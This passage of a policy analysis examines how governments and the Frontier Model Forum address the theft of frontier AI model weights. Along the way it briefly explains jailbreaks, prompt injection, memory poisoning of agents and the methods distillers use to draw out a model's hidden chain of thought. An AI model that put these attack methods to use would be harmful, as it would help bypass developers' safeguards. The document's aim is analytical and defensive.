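NIST has done some work on model theft. In January 2025 it published a second draft of guidance on the misuse of powerful models, which included managing the risk of model theft as an objective. In August 2025 it proposed several overlays for AI systems to its SP 800-53 catalogue, including one for developers. The draft SL5 standard is an overlay on the same catalogue, so NIST could adopt parts of it without starting from scratch. However, NIST's guidance is voluntary, and no law specifically establishes its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with frontier developers. A U.S. House bill (H.R. 8516) would do so, but would make CAISI's work depend on the money available each year.

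Defence contracts could make AI security standards binding. Section 1513 of the defence law tells the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security standards for AI, which will become requirements in the relevant contracts, according to the national security law publication Lawfare. The summary of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) says the Pentagon must also weigh the costs of its requirements against the benefits. The standards are meant to reduce the Pentagon's own risk from using AI, so a contractor could meet that purpose by securing the copy of a model it runs for the military while protecting its next, unreleased model less well.

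S.4656, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill on the Pentagon's frontier AI contractors, lists the theft or exfiltration of model weights among its "covered incidents". It has not become law.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers, but lets them choose the level of protection. They also have to report serious incidents, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer would not have to report a theft by an intelligence service that then used the model quietly.

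### Britain and the European Union

Britain offers advice on AI security. In November 2023 its National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for secure AI development with its American counterpart and agencies from more than a dozen other countries. The guidelines cover attackers who obtain the weights directly and those who copy a model by querying it. The government added a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security in January 2025. Both documents are general guidance for many kinds of organisation, and neither sets out how to stop a top-priority state operation. AISI is best known for measuring what models can do to other people's networks, which helps developers judge the threat but not build defences.

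Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required any company that provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission can fine companies that fail to comply.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they mean to stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others they expect. The code doesn't list states explicitly, so each company decides whether its model is valuable enough for a state to want. Signatories also agree to protect unreleased weights, for example by encrypting them and keeping a register of every place that holds a copy.

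The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This makes sense if the only concern is what a thief could do with the model, since anyone could download a better one. But the duty can also lapse within months if open-weight models stay close behind the frontier.

| Measure | What it provides | Treatment of weight theft | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
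| NSA advice on running AI systems | Voluntary standard | Covers weights, for organisations running other developers' models | Published 2024 |
| Section 6601 | Guidance from the NSA | Theft by states is the main subject | In force, no public guidance |
| June 2026 executive order | Framework for testing models | Covers security while the government has access | Framework finished but secret |
| June 2026 memorandum | Intelligence, vetting, research and technical support | Covers advanced AI generally | Deadline passed, no partnership announced |
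| Section 1513 | Duty through defence contracts | Covers AI that the Pentagon buys | In force, applies through new standards |
| California's act | Duty to publish security practices | Covers unreleased weights, at a level the developer chooses | Took effect January 2026 |
| British guidelines and code | Voluntary standard | Covers weights in general terms | Published 2023 and 2025 |
| EU AI Act and code | Duty, with a voluntary code | Covers states only if the company expects them | In force |

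### Has any government accepted the task?

On paper, the US government has taken on the problem of state theft of model weights. The NSA has been required since December 2025 to write guidance against such theft, and four parts of the government have been under orders since June 2026 to help willing companies. Both measures came after CoSAI, OpenSSF and OWASP chose their subjects, so they can't be the original reason for those choices. At most, they might explain why the coalitions haven't changed course since.

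Companies also can't tell which security measures they are responsible for. Suppose a developer at SL3 is deciding whether to pay for a vetting programme like the one at SL4. The White House has said that agencies may help with vetting, but not which staff they would check, when they would start or who would pay. The developer could wait for the government, or pay for a programme that the government might later duplicate. A defence contractor rarely faces this choice, because its contract sets out what it must do.

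The explanation fits SL5 best, since RAND and others think companies will need government help to get there, but it fits SL3 and SL4 poorly, since experts believe companies can reach those levels with private funding. A coalition that left SL5 to the NSA could still write about central storage of weights, limits on outgoing data and insider threats.

Older partnerships between agencies and companies suggest that a joint forum would not necessarily fill the gap either. In the Enduring Security Framework, the NSA, CISA and companies worked together on threats to critical systems. Its published work includes guidance on software supply chains and an assessment of open radio networks that the NSA announced in September 2022. These, too, are concerns that many companies share. The group operated under the advisory council that the Department of Homeland Security abolished in March 2025, and it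 is unclear whether the group still meets.

Secret work could change this assessment. The NSA may have finished its guidance and given it to three or four companies. Those companies and the government would then be dividing the work between them, but the other coalition members would not know about it.

### The case for government leadership

Companies can't do some parts of the job, such as threatening to retaliate against a foreign state, reading its communications or granting security clearances. This helps explain why a national deterrence strategy topped the importance ranking by Gekker and colleagues.

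Nevo proposes a programme led from the White House. It would begin with a study of whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, followed by small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them. The pilots would test the security technology, train staff and give the government somewhere to move a model if its developer discovered only after training how dangerous it was. The government would then build full-scale sites, which it would own and companies would help run, much as contractors run the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

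Other parts of the plan would help developers secure their own facilities. The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. Commercial testers can't legally or practically reproduce all of this. The government would also fund tamper-resistant hardware and speed up security clearances for key staff so they could receive classified warnings. Nevo argues that most of these tools need not slow AI research, because the country could develop them now and decide later whether to use them.

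Banerjee and Aarne also want intelligence agencies to test the laboratories' defences, but they put more weight on voluntary measures. They want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where developers and security agencies exchange warnings, and government research agencies to recruit three programme managers for work on AI integrity. These measures would cost far less than new data centres, but they would not provide a building that could withstand an SL5 attack.

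The argument for public money is stronger for unreleased models. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, like Banerjee, treats their theft as the greater danger. A developer earns nothing directly from a model it hasn't released, so it has less immediate revenue to cover the cost of guarding it.

### Worries about government leadership

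Developers would have to trust agencies that also want access to their models. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Access might mean anything from an ordinary account to a copy running inside a government network. A copy of the weights on a government network would also need protection, and the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

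Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon is already strained. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so Anthropic would be revealing its defences to part of the department it is suing. Yet Defense One reports that the NSA has been using Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally, so cooperation is possible despite the dispute.

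The June memorandum gives developers another reason for caution. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. Commanders would understandably want this, but a developer whose weights sat in a government-owned building would have little power to enforce its own limits on their use.

The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and it can use a software flaw for that only until someone fixes it. A laboratory might need to know about the same flaw to protect its weights. The US government has a process for deciding which flaws to disclose, but the NSA, which gains from secrecy, takes part in the decision.

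Secrecy makes all of this harder to check. VandeHei, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), likened the agency's recent efforts to a secret regulatory regime. The civil liberties group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), criticised the June memorandum for speeding up the use of AI in national security while paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights. A protection programme run by the same agencies would face the same distrust, even if its only purpose were to stop theft.

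Developers could avoid some of these problems by keeping the weights in their own buildings and accepting intelligence and test attacks from the US government. The government would then learn their weaknesses without holding their models. Developers would still have to pay for an SL5 site themselves, and the government would still have to decide how much classified information to share with them.

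## The Frontier Model Forum, whose members hold the weights

If customers and security vendors steer the broad coalitions away from weight theft, a consortium without them should focus on it more. The Frontier Model Forum is such a consortium. Its six members in June 2026 were all large developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Yet the Forum has published only one paper on protecting weights, in July 2024, which describes general good practice and does not mention states.

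### Twenty-three publications

In September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports. The table sorts them by main subject, judged mostly from their titles.

| Main subject | Issue briefs | Technical reports |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out how it will manage a model's dangers | 2 | 5 |
| Biological misuse | 5 | 0 |
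| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 4 | 0 |
| Protecting models from theft | 1 | 0 |
| Distillation | 1 | 0 |
| Security of AI agents | 1 | 0 |
| Using AI for cyber defence | 1 | 0 |
| Sharing information and reporting incidents | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 5 |

Sixteen of the 23 papers, those in the top three rows, mostly concern the harm a model could do or help its users do, and how a developer should test for and limit that harm. The Forum's research funding has had a similar focus. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) says its partnership with the AI Safety Fund has allocated more than $10 million, and gives a test of models' virology knowledge as an example of the results.

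Four of the Forum's 23 papers are mainly about security, and one of those four deals with guarding weights. One in 23 is a smaller share than CoSAI's one in 14, but the comparison is unfair to the Forum because CoSAI works only on security, while the Forum covers frontier safety as a whole.

The technical reports do not fill the gap, although safety frameworks usually include a promise about security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) concentrates on safeguards in the model and the system around it. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is about attackers who use a model to hack other people.

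The Forum's newest output, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* (November 2026), is also about misuse. A jailbreak is a reproducible way of getting a model to do something its safeguards are supposed to prevent. The framework rates jailbreaks by how much hacking ability they unlock, how wide a range of abilities that is, and how easily someone could discover and use them. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compared it to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. Anthropic had earlier published a draft of its own severity scale, which it was developing with partners.

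This work assumes that attackers reach the model through the developer's interface. Someone who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can train the refusals away. Much of the Frontier Model Forum's advice on safeguards therefore depends on its members keeping their weights from being stolen. But in November, when the Forum listed the next priorities for its cyber and security workstreams, it didn't mention protecting weights. It listed stronger safeguards, ways of assessing models' hacking abilities, and shared approaches to AI-enabled attacks.

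### The 2024 paper on security

The Forum published its one paper on guarding models 13 days after CoSAI's launch. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, it argued that nobody can assure the safety of advanced AI without controls that protect models from theft. Its recommendations included:

- encrypting weights in storage and whenever they travel over a network;
- giving each person and program only the access their work requires;
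- requiring at least two administrators to cooperate on critical tasks;
- logging what staff do and looking for unusual behaviour;
- testing the company's defences with simulated attacks, and searching for signs that an intruder is already inside.

The Forum's advice and RAND's SL3 both include two-person approval and a programme against insider threats. RAND also specifies how many people may copy the weights and how often the company must screen those people, but the Forum gives no such figures. The Forum's encryption advice leaves the weights exposed while a processor is using them, a gap that RAND's SL4 closes with confidential computing. The Forum doesn't recommend limiting outgoing data, isolating networks or vetting staff. It refers to malicious actors and insiders in general terms and names no state, so a developer can't tell which attackers these measures should stop.

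The Forum wanted to document "consensus approaches", which it drew from its members' publications and talks with their security experts. That probably explains why the advice is so general. Six companies can easily agree to recommend what they all already do, since it requires no change from any of them.

The Forum called the 2024 paper the first in a series and said that future briefs would go into greater depth on approaches "unique to frontier model security". More than two years later, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Security Workstream* page describes frontier systems as "high-value targets" for adversaries, but it lists only three publications: the 2024 paper, one on using AI for cyber defence, and one on distillation. The Forum also published a paper on agents in June 2026. None of the later publications goes further than the 2024 paper on protecting weights.

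The Forum's public position has also shifted. In a 2024 paper, it said that developers must combine conventional security with practices tailored to the unique risks of frontier AI. In June 2026 its director, Chris Meserole, told US legislators that "the novelty of frontier AI capabilities does not demand novel security practices", and the Forum cited the 2024 paper in support. Meserole added that companies should adapt established practices where necessary.

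Meserole is right about most attackers. For example, ordinary good practice would have prevented the misconfiguration that revealed details of Anthropic's Mythos Preview early. But his claim doesn't hold for the most capable states, because the draft SL5 standard calls for AI chips with protections that commercial suppliers don't yet offer.

The Forum does discuss hostile states. Meserole told the legislators that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced agents to carry out cyberattacks. He worried about small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which have weak defences. He discussed states using AI and distilling American models, but never stealing weights.

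### The same interest in agents

Much of CoSAI's recent work is about agents, possibly because its members include customers and vendors. But the Forum has no such members, and it has worked on agents too. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on agent security, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) named four main concerns: unintended actions by agents, leaks of sensitive data, tampering with models, and unsafe configuration. It left out weight theft, which was reasonable because the government had asked only about agents.

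In June the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) covered mostly the same topics as CoSAI's guidance. Besides prompt injection and compromised tools, it described memory poisoning, in which an attacker gradually corrupts what an agent remembers between tasks. It also explained some newer defences, including CaMeL, which turns the user's command into a small program before the agent acts on it. A separate interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so a sentence hidden in an email can't silently add a step.

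The Forum also repeated a rule of thumb called the "lethal trifecta", which holds that an agent becomes dangerous when it can read private data, receive content from strangers, and send messages out. For risky uses, the Forum suggested denying each agent at least one of these abilities. Its example is an email assistant, but the rule would also suit a frontier developer's own systems. A coding agent that can open stored weights, reads outside software libraries and has an internet connection has all three abilities, and cutting the connection would make it far harder for an attacker to use the agent to steal the model.

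All six members have a commercial interest in agents that customers trust, so the Forum's record doesn't refute the commercial explanation. But sponsors without frontier weights can't be the whole reason consortia choose these subjects, because frontier developers choose similar ones when they meet on their own.

### How distillers work

The Forum has done more about distillation than about weight theft, although both let an outsider acquire the abilities of a member's model. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls distillation "adversarial" when someone else distils a developer's model covertly, often in breach of the developer's terms.

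The most valuable material is a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its final answer. Developers usually hide it, so distillers look for ways to draw it out:

- They ask for step-by-step solutions to hard science problems and save each problem with its reasoning and answer.
- They write a chain of reasoning themselves and ask the model to criticise and improve it, which shows how the model would have approached the problem.
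- They have the model grade other answers and explain its criteria, and then use the explanations as training data.

In another method, the distiller trains a second program to tell the stronger model's answers from the copy's, then adjusts the copy until the program can't tell them apart.

The Forum points out that people also use all these methods for harmless reasons. Students ask for worked solutions, and many companies use models as graders. A provider can rarely tell from a single request whether the customer's purpose is harmless.

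This paper also gives reason to doubt that secrecy prevents the Forum from writing about theft. A would-be distiller could learn from it which requests to make and which abilities other distillers have targeted, and it contains little about defences. If the Forum could publish that, it could probably publish a general account of how to guard weights.

### Why rivals cooperate against it

By April 2026, two months after the Forum's paper, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, US authorities estimate that distillation costs the labs billions of dollars a year in revenue.

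Companies can work together more easily on distillation than on weight theft because distillation leaves traces they can compare. Suppose a firm wants three billion tokens of answers and spreads its requests over 3,000 accounts, 1,000 at each of three developers. Each account collects a million tokens, which wouldn't look strange for a business customer. But if the developers compared notes and found accounts at all three sending the same physics problems through the same proxy service, they would have good reason to block them. No developer could see this pattern alone, and finding it together would take each only some analysts' time. Weight theft leaves fewer clues to compare, since intrusions are presumably rarer and the victim may not notice them for years.

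Distillation also costs all the leading developers money, because a company that distills Claude can undercut GPT and Gemini as well as Claude. An intelligence service that steals weights for its own use takes no customers from any developer, so the developers lose less from it, even if the public loses more.

Embarrassment may also make developers more willing to talk about distillation than about stolen weights. Reporting distillation implies that others want to copy the developer's model, whereas reporting stolen weights means admitting that its security failed. None of the companies has given this as a reason.

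The US government has also drawn attention to distillation. In April 2026 the White House warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. The same month the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which despite its name is a response to distillation. The institute objects that discussions often assume distillation is a form of theft. Counting official statements about "model theft" will therefore overestimate interest in weight theft.

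When US agencies made their accusations in September, they thought the Chinese government probably knew of the distillation campaigns, which makes distillation partly a state matter. The Forum's members were already cooperating against it, so they are evidently willing to work together against a foreign threat when the work takes few resources and protects their sales.

Meserole argued in his testimony that distillation endangers the public because a distilled copy has the original model's abilities without its safeguards. Foreign rivals can use the copy to attack the United States, and if they publish it, anyone else can too. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights, since a thief gets the complete model instead of an imitation and can remove its safeguards. The public safety argument therefore doesn't explain why the Forum has worked on distillation but published so little about weight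 theft, while the revenue argument does.

### The information-sharing agreement

The Forum also has a private channel for sharing information about risks specific to frontier AI, under an agreement its members signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. Participation is voluntary and was initially limited to members.

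| What members may share | The Forum's examples | Bearing on weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that compromise the safety, security or function of frontier models | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | Possible, but the examples concern models' behaviour |
| Threats of unauthorised access to frontier models, or of manipulation | Likely attackers, their methods, the traces they leave | Direct |
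| Dangerous abilities of models | Weapons development, hacking, acting autonomously | None |

Stealing weights is plainly a form of unauthorised access, so the agreement covers warnings about it. If Anthropic found an intruder in its storage systems, it could tell Google which tools the intruder used and what to look for. It is less clear whether the agreement covers lessons about defence, such as a finding that engineers keep switching off a limit on outgoing data. A member could argue that this habit compromises the security of its models, but the habit looks quite unlike the Forum's examples.

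The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which recipients may use the information they receive, including detecting threats, spotting unauthorised access, preparing for incidents and fixing weaknesses in their own systems. These four would all help a company protect its weights. The Forum says it kept the scope narrow so that the information would reach the teams that could act on it.

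It is harder to establish what members have exchanged. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* called the details of the agreement's use "unclear". In its February 2026 update the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and hacking prompts that could serve legitimate or dangerous purposes. The Forum said in May that the exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no figures and didn't mention any attempted theft of weights.

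The Forum recognises that companies share less when they fear penalties or a loss of competitive position. It warns in particular against arrangements that oblige a company to report a problem to a regulator once it has told other companies. For these reasons, a company might keep an attempted theft of its weights to itself, even if an agreement allows it to share the information.

The Forum plans to extend the arrangement to other frontier developers and possibly to governments. It also wants to distribute tools that are "too sensitive to release publicly", so some of its future work will never appear on its publications page.

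### What a count of publications misses

Outsiders can't rule out that the six companies regularly warn one another about attempts to steal their weights. But the Forum's partly private work on other sensitive subjects has left public evidence. It has published five briefs on biological misuse, in addition to preparing resources only for members. On distillation, it published a paper, its director testified to Congress, and the press found out about the data sharing within about two months. A large private effort on weight theft would probably have left similar evidence.

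A rough calculation shows how strong that argument is. Suppose someone thinks a major private effort is as likely as not. They also think there would be no new public trace 40 percent of the time if the effort existed and 90 percent of the time if it didn't. After seeing no trace, they should put the chance of a major effort at 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.45), or about 31 percent. The inputs are guesses, but under most reasonable ones the lack of a trace makes a major effort less likely without ruling it out.

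The Forum may also leave the subject to others. The draft SL5 standard's acknowledgements list security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI, who may have seen no point in writing a second document for the Forum. That would explain the missing briefs even if the Forum is interested in the problem, but not why its director told Congress that frontier AI needs no novel security practices.

A sharing agreement can help members warn one another about an intruder's methods, but however actively they use it, it doesn't pay for an isolated network, commit anyone to build one, or give members the right to inspect one another's defences.

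Three of the members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, may set up a body that could do some of this. They hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They have modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. They first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order won too little support within the administration. The new body's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the approval of outside auditors. An auditor with access to a laboratory's buildings and networks could check how well the laboratory guards its weights, but the reported plans don't include a standard for that. The companies also haven't said how the body would enforce its rules.
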